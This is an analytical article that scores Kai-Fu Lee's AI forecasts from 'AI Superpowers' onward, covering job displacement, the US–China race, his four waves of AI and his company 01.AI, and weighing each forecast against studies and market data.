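# Kai-Fu Lee's AI forecasts, from "AI Superpowers" to "AI 2041", scored

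## Who is Kai-Fu Lee, and what did he forecast?

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taiwanese computer scientist, investor and author whose book *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* (2018) brought his forecasts about artificial intelligence to a wide public. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 for work on Sphinx, a speech-recognition system, and joined Apple in 1990. He helped set up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 and ran Google China from 2005 to 2009. He then founded Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing venture capital firm, and in 2023 he founded 01.AI, which set out to build large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text and able to write, answer questions, code and carry out tasks.

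Lee is best known for forecasting that AI would be able to do 40 to 50 percent of jobs within about fifteen years. He also expected China to catch up with the United States in AI and perhaps pass it, with every other country far behind. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was at least decades away. He later published a book of scenarios for 2041 and listed the companies he expected to survive the competition among model makers.

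### His stake in the outcome

Lee has had a financial stake in most of these forecasts. *The Full Impact of AI May Still Be Unclear* (Klein, 2017) reported that half of the $1.3 billion Sinovation had invested by late 2017 was in AI, and by 2023 the firm managed $3 billion in Chinese technology assets, according to TIME. In *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a public conversation about the book at the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee said the firm invested "basically" only in China. Several of the technologies he cited there as threats to jobs were his own investments: a lending app that decides on a loan in about two seconds, automated fast food, and a $300,000 robot dishwasher. He also cited Face++, a face-recognition company in the same portfolio, both as an example of technology that could eliminate front-desk and security jobs and as evidence that Chinese engineers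 could beat Google's.

The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review* (2020) asked whether Lee was biased. The reviewer thought readers of a book that seems "very pro China" should know where its author invests, but did not question Lee's integrity.

His interests have since shifted towards 01.AI. The company no longer builds its own foundation models. It adapts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and sells them to businesses, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (2026). It plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027. In October 2026 it announced an investment of hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed investors, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). In November 2026 Lee estimated that Chinese open-weight models, the kind his company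 adapts and sells, were only six to 12 months behind the leading American ones, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Chinese companies are born to make money'*.

Some of Lee's statements don't favor his own investments. His March 2025 list of likely survivors left out 01.AI, which had given up pre-training trillion-parameter models two months earlier, as TechNode (2025) noted. (Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a large language model, when it learns from a huge body of data.) The list did include Alibaba, whose cloud unit had backed 01.AI. A warning about mass job loss is also awkward publicity for an AI investor, though it implies that the products work. Lee's interests don't make his forecasts wrong, but they are a good reason to check each one against outside evidence and to give little weight to his own grading of himself.

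### The age of implementation

Most of Lee's 2018 forecasts rest on the idea that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, can find the features that matter without a programmer choosing them in advance. In the CBS News interview *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, he explained that in the early days of AI, a programmer who wanted a computer to tell Larry from John wrote rules about eye size and face shape. With deep learning, the programmer supplies pictures of both men and the system finds the difference. Similarly, a lending system given everything on a borrower's phone can discover that battery level correlates slightly with repayment.

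Lee was clear that the method had limits. It needed huge amounts of data, worked in one domain at a time, and needed a goal that a computer could measure, such as a default rate or advertising revenue.

Lee believed that deep learning was the only true breakthrough in some sixty years of AI research and that another was not in sight. In Lee (2018), *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an essay adapted from the book, he compared the moment to the spread of electricity, when people used something they already understood to light rooms and power trains. He called the new period the "age of implementation", following an "age of discovery" in which brilliant researchers had held the advantage. He argued that the main discoveries had been made and that success would go to whoever applied them fastest with the most data.

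Lee based his jobs forecast on deep learning's ability to beat people at single tasks. He thought that most jobs were single tasks repeated, such as truck-driving, telemarketing, fruit picking and assembly-line work. Once a company has the system running, he argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis—and Proposes a Solution*, it pays only for servers, electricity and bandwidth, and its competitors have to automate as well. Holding back would not help a country for long, because if the United States kept driverless trucks off its highways, Chinese companies would gather the data, improve the trucks and export them. Lee expected AI to destroy jobs in about one generation, whereas earlier technologies took a century or more, which left time for new kinds of work to appear.

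He chose estimates near the top of the published range, which he put at nine to about 46 percent of jobs, because he thought most studies counted only one machine replacing one worker. He thought they missed cases such as a successful lending app, which could end a bank's need for loan officers.

Lee's forecast depends mostly on the step from "a machine can do this" to "a machine will", which is also the step he argues for least. In *Tech Companies Should Stop Pretending A.I. Won't Destroy Jobs*, an article from late 2017, he acknowledged the objection that machines would take over only parts of many jobs and that companies would move people to other work. He replied that this would not stop the inevitable. That addresses whether the losses will come, but a forecast with a deadline also has to justify its timing.

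Lee based his case for China on people and data. He argued that if the algorithms are common knowledge, a country needs many competent engineers more than a few great scientists. He reckoned that the United States had ten times as many of the world's top thousand or so experts, but that China had more of the next hundred thousand and far more of the million after that. He also credited Chinese companies with three to four times as many users as their American counterparts and three to four times as much data on each user, which he rounded to a tenfold advantage. Lee pointed to capital as well, writing in a book excerpt published by Asia Society that Chinese investors supplied 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017.

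The data figure is less certain than it looks. When IEEE Spectrum asked whether Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, really had more data than Google, Lee conceded that Google probably had more users but pointed to the depth and uniformity of Tencent's data. His claim about Chinese strength was also narrower than the headlines suggested. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that China was ahead in building and selling applications but "still substantially behind" in the technology itself.

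On the same premise, Lee thought general AI was remote. He said it would require reasoning, common sense, planning, creativity, thinking across domains, and even self-awareness and emotion. In the 2018 essay, he wrote that this would take dozens of big breakthroughs and that the field had produced one. He concluded that nobody knew enough even to estimate a date. Yet he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "pretty confident" it would not come within twenty years, and told CBS that it would not come within thirty, "and possibly never". He had another basis for "possibly never" besides the pace of research, since he said that he believed in the sanctity of the soul and saw no way to explain love and compassion in terms of neural networks.

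Lee told the Council that his argument assumed no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, "and that may very well be wrong". If a new breakthrough did come, he expected the United States to lead it. Large language models are a test of that assumption because, although they are still deep learning, they are not confined to one domain and do not depend on people labelling the data. Lee stressed the second point in a talk to The Economic Club of New York (2024), where he said that the builder supplies the data and the model trains itself.

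If the premise is wrong, Lee's case for a distant AGI is weaker, and so, by his own account, is his case for China. His jobs forecast could still hold, and even become more likely, because more general AI can do more kinds of work, including creative work he had thought safe. He might then be right about the number of jobs at risk but wrong about which ones.

### The main forecasts

Lee repeated his forecasts often, and the numbers changed. *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%* (Ma, 2024) traced the best-known jobs figure to a 2017 television interview. The jobs forecast from *AI Superpowers* appears in a reader's notes on the book, *AI Superpowers Kai Fu Lee*. On China, The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018) reported that the country would lead within five years, while Chandler (2018) interpreted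 the book as predicting this within a decade, in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*. The book is more precise, dividing AI into four waves (internet, business, perception and autonomous AI) and estimating the balance between the two countries in each. The list of surviving model makers comes from Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025).

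| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI will probably replace 50 percent of human jobs | 2027 | Ma |
| November 2017 | AI can do 50 percent of current job tasks | 2027–2032 | Klein |
| Late 2017 | Drivers lose their jobs to autonomous vehicles | China 2027–2032, US 2032–2037 | Lee |
| 2018 | AI can replace 40 to 50 percent of US jobs | 2033 | *AI Superpowers Kai Fu Lee* |
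| 2018 | China takes the overall lead in AI | 2023 or 2028, depending on the report | The Register, Chandler |
| 2018 | A US–China balance for each of the four waves, such as 60–40 to China in internet AI | 2023 | *AI Superpowers* |
| 2018 | AGI needs dozens of breakthroughs and is nowhere near | None given | Lee |
| January 2019 | 40 percent of the world's jobs are "displaceable" | 2034 | CBS News |
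| January 2019 | No AGI within 30 years, possibly never | 2049 | CBS News |
| 2021 | Ten scenarios of life with AI, written with the novelist Chen Qiufan | 2041 | *AI 2041* |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance come to dominate in China; xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may lead in the US | None given | Bloomberg |

### How to score them

Lee's forecasts don't consistently separate what machines can do from what has happened to workers. In the CBS interview he said that automation would "displace" about 40 percent of jobs within fifteen years, but when the interviewer repeated the figure, he corrected the word to "displaceable". Reisinger (2019), in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, nonetheless reported that Lee believed robots *would* replace those jobs. Work is technically automatable if machines could do it, even if people still do, so a forecast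 about automatable work can come true while unemployment barely changes. Displacement is the actual loss of a job, or of demand for an occupation, because a machine does the work. Net job loss is smaller still because it subtracts the new jobs created.

Each claim gets one of five marks: right, partly right, wrong, still open, or too vague to score. Where Lee gave a range of years, the last year is the deadline. Some claims can be settled early. A forecast that AI will be able to do something by 2033 is right as soon as AI can do it, and "no AGI within 30 years" is wrong as soon as AGI exists. Otherwise, they stay open until their deadlines, 2033 and 2049.

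A claim is scored "too vague" if no outcome could clearly contradict it. Lee's 2017 article gave China "at least a 50/50 chance" of winning the AI race, which is compatible with either country winning. Klein reports that in November 2017 Lee also expected China to overtake the United States in robotics leadership within two years, but doesn't record how leadership would be measured.

Lee's later restatements do not change the wording or deadline of his original forecasts. In 2017 he forecast that half of human jobs would be replaced by 2027. When an interviewer asked him in March 2024 whether that forecast still held, he called it "uncannily accurate". ChatGPT had been out for more than a year by then, so anything he said about jobs at that point was a new forecast made with better information, and it earns no credit for foresight in 2017.

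## Is AI displacing 40 to 50 percent of jobs?

No, by 2025 employment had not fallen on anything like the scale Lee forecast, although in tests AI could already do a large share of the tasks in American jobs. How much this counts against him depends on the forecast, since he made several and press reports tend to merge them.

### One number, several forecasts

Lee made the earliest versions of this forecast in 2017. According to China Daily, he predicted in a book written with Wang Yonggang that AI would soon replace about half of all jobs, those that need "less than five seconds of thinking". He left out the five-second rule in his television forecast that year, which has a deadline of 2027. The television forecast is the boldest version because it is about jobs that people lose.

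The version about job *tasks*, which Fudzilla (2018) also quoted, is easier to satisfy. A receptionist who hands half the day's tasks to a machine still has a job, though the company may need fewer receptionists.

In *AI Superpowers*, as quoted by SF Magazine, Lee wrote that within 15 years AI would "technically be able to replace" around 40 to 50 percent of US jobs. Another passage, quoted in Warwick's *AI Superpowers is the best book about artificial intelligence I've read*, gives a window of ten to twenty years. Twenty years would put the deadline at 2038, but Lee kept repeating the fifteen-year figure, so 2033 is the date to hold him to. Around the same time, he told IEEE Spectrum that about half of the *world's* jobs were in danger, and that whether they would go in 15, 20 or 30 years was "debatable". The 40 percent figure he gave CBS in January 2019 was also for the whole world.

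The move from American jobs to the world's jobs matters because Lee expected software to affect employment before robots did, and much of the world's work is physical. Diana's (2018) summary of *AI Superpowers* gives Lee's figures for China, where over a quarter of workers were on farms and another quarter in industrial production, compared with less than 2 percent and around 18 percent in the United States. AI could therefore reach 40 percent of American jobs well before it reached 40 percent of the world's.

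Reporters and reviewers often lost these distinctions. South China Morning Post's *A jobless future is coming, says China tech guru Kai-Fu Lee* says automation will take 40 to 50 percent of jobs globally. SF Magazine compared the book's figure with the 24.9 percent unemployment of 1933, as if every job a machine could do meant a person out of work. McGregor, a friend of Lee's, expected reviewers to seize on the number and, in *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee's forthcoming book, 'AI Superpowers'*, asked them to notice the words "technical ability". His point is fair to the book, though Lee himself had used the cruder version on television a year earlier.

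### How many jobs he expected people to lose

AI and Faith's *AI Superpowers* points out that Lee did not expect job losses to match what machines could do. In his book, he argued that regulation, social friction and inertia would slow the losses and that new jobs would offset some of them. Together, these might halve net unemployment to between 20 and 25 percent, or even reduce it to 10 percent. That lowest figure is about a quarter of the book's famous "40 to 50 percent", although 10 percent unemployment would still mean a severe recession.

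In support, Lee cited a forecast by the consultancy Bain that employers would need 20 to 25 percent fewer workers by 2030. That would displace 30 to 40 million people in the United States, according to Diaz's reading notes on *AI Superpowers*. Bain also calculated that 80 percent of workers would be affected, through either lost jobs or lower wages.

According to the Computer History Museum, Lee expected unemployment to take 20 to 25 years to level off, and many more interesting jobs to take 30 to 40 years to appear. In the meantime, he expected people to retrain for less routine work and then lose that work to AI as well.

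Economists objected to this part of the book more than to any other. Atkinson, who runs a Washington technology think tank, accused Lee of the "lump of labor" fallacy in a review titled *AI Superpowers*. The fallacy is the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that a job lost to a machine is lost for good. Atkinson argued that companies automate to save money, and the savings go into lower prices or higher wages, so people have more to spend on other things that someone has to make. He said most legitimate studies put the share of jobs replaced at 10 to 25 percent and the resulting unemployment below 8 percent.

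Atkinson makes a good argument about where an economy ends up, but Lee's claim was mostly about speed. The process Atkinson describes takes time, because people have to open the new businesses and train the workers.

In *Review of AI Superpowers*, McAfee, a former chief economist of Microsoft, argues that we should ask whether AI raises or lowers the skill its users need, rather than whether it replaces human work, as most technologies do. A bulldozer does the work of hundreds of people with shovels but needs a more skilled operator, so it tends to push wages up. A cotton gin needs a less skilled worker than those it replaced, so it tends to push wages down. Since Lee described AI as good at single narrow tasks, McAfee expected it to work like the bulldozer, with a skilled accountant using an AI toolkit to prepare someone's taxes. That was a reasonable view of the AI of 2018, but it is less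 convincing for AI agents, which can carry out a whole series of steps and might do the accountant's part as well.

### What AI can do

*Agents, robots, and us* (McKinsey Global Institute, 2025) estimates that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of US work hours. By that measure, Lee's forecast that AI would be able to do half of current job tasks came true years before its last deadline, 2032, and is scored **right**. But he deserves little credit for foresight. *A Future That Works* (2017), from the same institute, had already put the automatable share of the world's work activities at about half, and Diaz's notes give a similar figure from Lee's own book. If half of all tasks were automatable in 2017, forecasting the same share for 2027 carried little risk. The measure also probably misses much of what changed with the arrival of large language models, since it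 rose only from about half to 57 percent over that period, even allowing for the first figure being global and the second covering only the United States.

Tests on real work are more informative. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, tested AI models on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations had written based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals compared the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half the comparisons. By December a newer OpenAI model had reached about 71 percent.

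Mazeika and colleagues got a very different result in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They gave AI agents complete freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game development, and assessed whether a client would accept the finished work. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects.

The two results are compatible because the tests measured different kinds of work. The OpenAI tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, while the freelance projects were longer, used many kinds of software and could fail at any point. A job is more like the freelance projects, with colleagues and changing instructions added. Both results also predate the agents of 2026, so they are best treated as a minimum for what those agents can do.

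The book's forecast, that AI will technically be able to replace 40 to 50 percent of US jobs by 2033, is therefore **still open**. To settle it, AI would have to be able to do every task in half of the jobs, not just half of the tasks in every job. But AI went from below half to 71 percent on the OpenAI test in about three months, and Lee has until 2033, so he looks more likely to be right than wrong. The 2019 version, 40 percent of the world's jobs by 2034, is also **still open** and less certain, because it depends more on robots.

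### What has happened to workers

The clearest sign of displacement so far comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks monthly employment at tens of thousands of firms, using data from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compares workers of different ages. In the first version, which used data through July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to the least exposed since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and they affected the number of jobs more than pay.

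Other explanations are possible. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, interest rates rose in 2022, and a change in tax law made software development more expensive. All of these would hurt young programmers, who are also among the workers most exposed to AI. The economists tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same firm, so that a company's general troubles would cancel out, and by checking that the pattern held without technology firms. These checks work less well for anything that makes firms across the economy stop hiring juniors in particular, since employers who are nervous about the future often freeze entry-level hiring first.

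*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), a Budget Lab at Yale study by Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and colleagues, found no discernible disruption to the American labor market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The study measured how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since the release and compared it with the years when computers and the internet spread. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early internet years, and the shift had begun before ChatGPT. The payroll study may also be right, because a measure this broad could easily miss a fall in hiring among people in their early twenties, but it would be very unlikely to miss the disappearance of half of all jobs.

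The unemployment rate also doesn't suggest displacement on that scale. It stayed between 4 and 5 percent throughout 2025, with roughly seven or eight million Americans out of work for any reason. Unemployment can understate displacement, because people who lose their jobs may find others or stop looking. But if tens of millions had been displaced and rehired elsewhere, the mix of occupations would have shifted sharply.

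Lee's 2017 forecast that AI would replace half of human jobs by 2027 is formally **still open**, with about a year left, but it is almost certain to be wrong. Lee has not conceded this. In March 2024, when US unemployment was below 4 percent, he called the forecast "uncannily accurate". According to Ma, his reason was that critics had thought him too aggressive and that generative AI had put everybody "on the bandwagon". That is evidence that opinion had moved towards him, not that anyone had lost a job. As a description of the labor market in 2024, his verdict was **wrong**.

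### Forty percent of American jobs

The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so 40 to 50 percent would be 64 to 80 million. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports a September 2026 McKinsey projection that about 36 million jobs will be displaced and about 41 million created by 2035.

| Measure | Millions of US jobs or workers | Share of 160 million |
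|---|---|---|
| Lee's 50 percent | 80 | 50% |
| Lee's 40 percent | 64 | 40% |
| McKinsey: displaced by 2035 | 36 | about 23% |
| McKinsey: workers who may need a new occupation | 11 | about 7% |
| McKinsey: created by 2035 | 41 | about 26% |

McKinsey's displacement figure of 36 million jobs is a little over half of Lee's lower figure of 64 million, and McKinsey allows two more years. Both figures could be correct, because Lee's is for jobs that AI could do, while McKinsey's is for jobs for which demand disappears.

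Lee and McKinsey disagree more sharply about what happens next. Lee's 20 to 25 percent unemployment would mean about 32 to 40 million people, if 160 million is again the base, and McKinsey's 36 million falls in the middle of that range. But Lee's figure is what remains after new jobs have absorbed some of the losses, whereas McKinsey's is the loss before any new jobs are counted. With new jobs included, McKinsey projects a net gain of about 5 million. So the two can nearly agree about how much work AI takes away while expecting very different amounts of unemployment, because they still differ over how many new jobs will follow, the subject of Atkinson's old complaint.

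McKinsey's projection is not entirely reassuring. Ganglani reports that only about one in seven displaced workers would have a smooth route to a new job, which is close to what Lee feared about retraining. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and nobody can check its projection until 2035.

On December 2, 2026, Lee said that 40 percent "would be a very conservative estimate", because language models and agents had improved faster than he predicted. This is **too vague to score** as a forecast because he gave no new percentage or date and did not say whether he meant jobs that AI could do or jobs that people would lose. It is plausible if he meant jobs that AI could do.

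### Which jobs?

Lee's most familiar examples in 2018, such as truck-driving, dishwashing and fruit picking, were manual. But according to Diaz, the book also named accountants, stock analysts, paralegals and radiologists. Lee expected office workers to be hit first because, as McAfee summarized it, robots are difficult and expensive. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a program that can assess a loan can be in every bank within months, whereas each dishwashing robot has to be built, delivered and repaired. Diana pointed out that Western knowledge workers would therefore feel the effects of AI before Chinese factory workers did.

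Lee's claim that white-collar work would go before blue-collar work is scored **partly right**. The order looks correct, but so far the losses are confined to a small group. It was a good prediction, and not an obvious one when public worry centered on robots and trucks. The payroll study fits it, since software development and customer service are among the occupations where young workers lost ground. Lee was not always consistent, however. In WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?*, a radio interview from September 2018, he said that AI would displace routine jobs "at the lowest end of the income spectrum".

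Some of his individual examples have held up badly. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reported that American radiology programs offered a record number of training places in 2025, and that pay and vacancies were also high, years after AI had begun to match radiologists at reading some kinds of scan. Reading scans is only part of the job, and hospitals, insurers and regulators all have a say in whether a machine may do it alone. McAfee predicted this sort of delay in 2018, arguing that AI would spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

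Lee's forecasts about drivers are harder to judge because he gave different dates. The latest of his late-2017 deadlines was 2037, but about a year later, as Reisinger reported, he gave a range of 15 to 25 years, which extends to 2044. These forecasts are **still open**.

Lee was much less successful at predicting which jobs were safe. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI could not do strategic work, which draws on many domains, or create something new, such as a drug or a style of painting. In December 2026 he put strategy and brainstorming among the work most at risk, along with analysis and "a lot of execution". The forecast that strategic and creative work was safe is scored **wrong**, and his later list contradicts at least half of it.

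Lee attributed the larger number of jobs at risk to the speed of AI progress, but speed doesn't explain this reversal. If he had misjudged only the speed, he would have named the right jobs and given dates that were too late. He had thought strategy was safe because deep learning worked in one domain at a time, and he misjudged what kind of technology was coming.

Lee also expected work that depends on trust and compassion, such as nursing, teaching, social work and psychiatry, to be safe for at least a couple of decades. He thought many people would refuse counseling from AI even if it became reasonably good at it. This forecast is **still open**. It is safer than his claim about creativity because it depends on what people will accept, so a machine that could do the work would not by itself disprove it.

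These jobs are central to his policy proposals. In 2018 he rejected a universal basic income and proposed a "social investment stipend", a government salary for people who do care work, community service or education. Taxes on the companies and individuals who grow rich from AI would fund it. In 2026 he again called for taxing AI wealth to support displaced workers, but admitted that poor countries probably won't have AI tycoons to tax.

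Lee has since changed his view of which work is safe from AI. Sina's *李开复：AI时代人的优势在“右脑”，可做出数据不能预测的事情* (2026) reported his advice to choose fields without data, because people cannot beat AI where data exists. He sees people's remaining strengths as empathy, taste and the vision to attempt something with no precedent, such as the iPhone, the reusable rocket or ChatGPT. Very few people do work like that, so it is not much help as career advice.

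On manual work, Lee contrasted an assembly line, where every step is standardized, with plumbing, where every house has a different problem. He expected open-ended manual jobs to be relatively hard to replace for the next five to ten years. The book had made a similar distinction, treating dexterity and unpredictable surroundings as difficult for machines. But Lee had also listed fruit picking, which involves both, among the exposed jobs.

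Lee also now thinks accountability limits job displacement, largely regardless of AI's ability. He said in December 2026 that AI "can't take accountability", so every consequential task needs a person who directs the AI workers and answers to management and shareholders for the result. He called this the most important job category in a company. The number of jobs it saves depends on how much AI work one person can responsibly oversee. Lee did not say how much that is, though he talked in the same interview about adding 10,000 AI workers to a company.

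## Did China catch up with the United States, and what became of Lee's company 01.AI?

China's best AI models have nearly caught up with America's, but the country remains far behind in computing power and private investment. 01.AI set out to build such models, stopped within two years, and now adapts other Chinese companies' models.

### The four waves

In *AI Superpowers*, Lee divided AI into four waves, largely according to where the data comes from. Internet AI recommends videos or goods by learning from what people do online, where every click or purchase automatically labels the data. Business AI learns from records that companies already keep, such as loan repayments and diagnoses. Perception AI uses cameras, microphones and other sensors to collect data that nobody captured before, as in face recognition. Autonomous AI combines the other three in machines that move, such as driverless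 cars and fruit-picking robots. Lee thought all four waves were under way at once but advancing at different speeds.

Lee gave a ratio for the balance between the two countries in each wave, and a second ratio for five years later. *The Four Waves Of AI* (Brown, 2021) summarizes the forecasts: a slight Chinese lead in internet AI, a large one in perception AI, a smaller American lead in business AI, and a tie in autonomous AI.

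Lee did not state a unit for the ratios, which could refer to users, revenue, technical quality or something else. He was also inconsistent. His book rated the two countries level in internet AI, but in McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, he gave the United States the lead.

The size of China's lead in surveillance cameras depends on whether they are counted in total or per person. The research firm IHS Markit estimated that China had about 350 million in 2018 and the United States about 70 million, a split of 83–17. That already exceeded the 80–20 split that Lee forecast for 2023. Per person, the two countries were almost level, with one camera for every 4.1 people in China and one for every 4.6 in the United States.

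The marks below therefore cover only which country would lead and which way the balance would move. Each indicator is a rough proxy for a whole wave.

| Wave | China's share in 2018, according to Lee | His forecast for 2023 | China's share on one indicator | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | 50% | 60% | ByteDance's revenue against Meta's: 47% in 2023, about 50% in early 2025 | Partly right |
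| Perception AI | 60% | 80% | Surveillance cameras in use: 83% in 2018 | Right |
| Business AI | 10% | 30% | Yonyou's revenue against Salesforce's: 4% in 2023, 3% in 2024 | Partly right |
| Autonomous AI | 10% | 50% | Baidu's robotaxi rides against Waymo's: 81% in 2023, 36% in late 2025 | Partly right |

ByteDance owns TikTok, which VentureBeat notes became the world's most downloaded app because of its recommendations. ByteDance's revenue was about $120 billion in 2023, against $135 billion for Meta, and it matched Meta's in the first half of 2025. This falls short of the Chinese lead that Lee predicted.

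Lee correctly predicted that the United States would stay ahead in business AI, but China did not make up ground as he had expected. Yonyou, one of China's largest business software companies, had revenue of about $1.4 billion in 2023, while its American counterpart Salesforce had about $35 billion. Those figures cover all their software, not just AI. In an October 2025 talk that VentureBeat covered, Lee himself said the United States would clearly lead in enterprise adoption because Chinese companies were not in the habit of paying for software subscriptions.

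The lead in robotaxi rides passed from China to the United States. Baidu reported about three million rides in 2023, many with a safety operator on board, while Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, gave about 700,000. By late 2025 Waymo was giving about 450,000 paid rides a week, and Baidu's peak was about 250,000. China is stronger in robots. Lee said in the same talk that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, was ahead of everyone in affordable humanoids, and that American venture capitalists didn't fund robotics the way Chinese ones did. So a tie was a reasonable guess for autonomous AI as a whole, although it didn't fit robotaxi rides in either year.

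Press reports also said Lee forecast that China would take the *overall* lead, by 2023 or 2028 depending on the report. The 2023 version is **wrong**. The 2028 version is **still open**, but China would have to overtake the United States within about two years.

### Two superpowers, one of them much richer

Lee predicted that the gap between China and the United States would look small beside the gap between those two and everyone else. He wrote that other countries would "be left to pick up the scraps" (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

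Lee was right about models. Stanford HAI (2026) counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, which ranked third. China had narrowed the gap quickly. Fudan University gives the American lead as 61 to 15 in 2023 and 40 to 15 in 2024. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, found that by August 2026 the two countries accounted for nearly all the estimated computing power behind the frontier models in one large database.

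But the United States leads China by a wide margin in AI computing power and private investment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google holding about a quarter of the world total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data to put China's share at around 11 percent, measured by electrical power. China's share of actual computation is probably lower, because its domestic chips tend to do less work for the same electricity. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to The Next Web (2026). That comparison leaves out much of the Chinese state's support, but it still shows a large change from 2017, when Lee could say that Chinese investors supplied nearly half the world's venture funding for AI.

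Lee's two-power thesis is **right** about who would build the leading models. In computing power, however, the United States leads China by more than China could lead any other country, which is the reverse of what Lee described.

The best-known estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones is 2.7 percent, which Fudan University gives for 2026. The figure seems to come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The Next Web reported that the top American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7 percent of the lower score, but that percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing any comparison.

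The gap in points is more useful. On this kind of scale, the higher-rated model should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons, where d is the gap in points. For a gap of 39 points, that is about 56 percent, so users would prefer the American model slightly more often than not.

Many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models, so a lag in months is a better measure of who is at the frontier. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

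Lee's own estimates have varied. In March 2025 he told Reuters, in an interview carried by The News, that the gap had been six to nine months but had probably narrowed to three in some core technologies, and that China was ahead in certain areas. His November 2026 estimate of six to 12 months for open-weight models is more cautious and fits Epoch AI's average reasonably well. It is also less flattering to the models his company sells than Epoch AI's separate finding that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

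A lag of a few months matters less to customers who want a cheap model they can run themselves. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. According to The Next Web, Lee has ruled out selling in the United States because buyers there are wary of Chinese software. But an American company can download a Chinese model and keep its data on its own servers.

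### Why data mattered less than he expected

Lee expected China to do well mainly because of its supply of data. "If data is the new oil, China is the new OPEC," he said in a talk reported by Stanford Engineering. He meant records of mobile payments, shopping and app use, which are very useful for recommending videos or assessing loans.

Large language models learn mostly from text, much of it on the public internet, so a company doesn't need a billion people's payment histories to train one. By December 2024 Lee was describing different constraints. In *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024), he said that text was still the most concentrated source of intelligence and that the world's supply was growing slowly. He also said that adding chips brought diminishing returns, because the machines spend more and more of their time passing data to one another. Two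 chips might do the work of 1.95, but going from 100,000 to 200,000 might add little.

Chips still mattered. American companies kept buying them on a huge scale and stayed ahead, while export controls restricted what Chinese companies could buy. But computing power doesn't decide everything, since China has about a ninth of the world's supply and is only months behind. The other half of Lee's case, that China had a great many competent engineers, has held up better than the half about data. Lee told Reuters that China had taken the lead in infrastructure software engineering, the work of getting more out of the same chips. His evidence was DeepSeek, the Chinese startup whose cheaply trained model surprised American companies in January 2025.

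Lee's case for China also assumed that no big breakthrough was coming. That assumption proved wrong within a few years, but he deserves some credit because America led the way, as he had said it would. In a November 2026 *Fortune Daily* interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said the United States was "way ahead" on breakthroughs.

The four waves have the same weakness. Lee sorted AI by source of data and assumed that each source would produce its own kind of system, but large language models do work from all four waves after training on other people's writing, which wasn't the basis of any wave. A chatbot reaches consumers online like internet AI, but it doesn't depend on their clicks. Companies buy it for the tasks of business AI, though it arrives already trained without their records. It can interpret pictures and speech like perception AI, and as an agent it can act without a person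 directing each step, like autonomous AI.

### 01.AI's retreat from model-building

Lee's "age of implementation" was also advice to invest in companies that use AI, because the technology itself would be available to everyone. 01.AI began by pursuing both the technology and its applications. Lee described the company's strength as combining models, computing infrastructure and applications, according to 虎嗅网's *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？* (2026).

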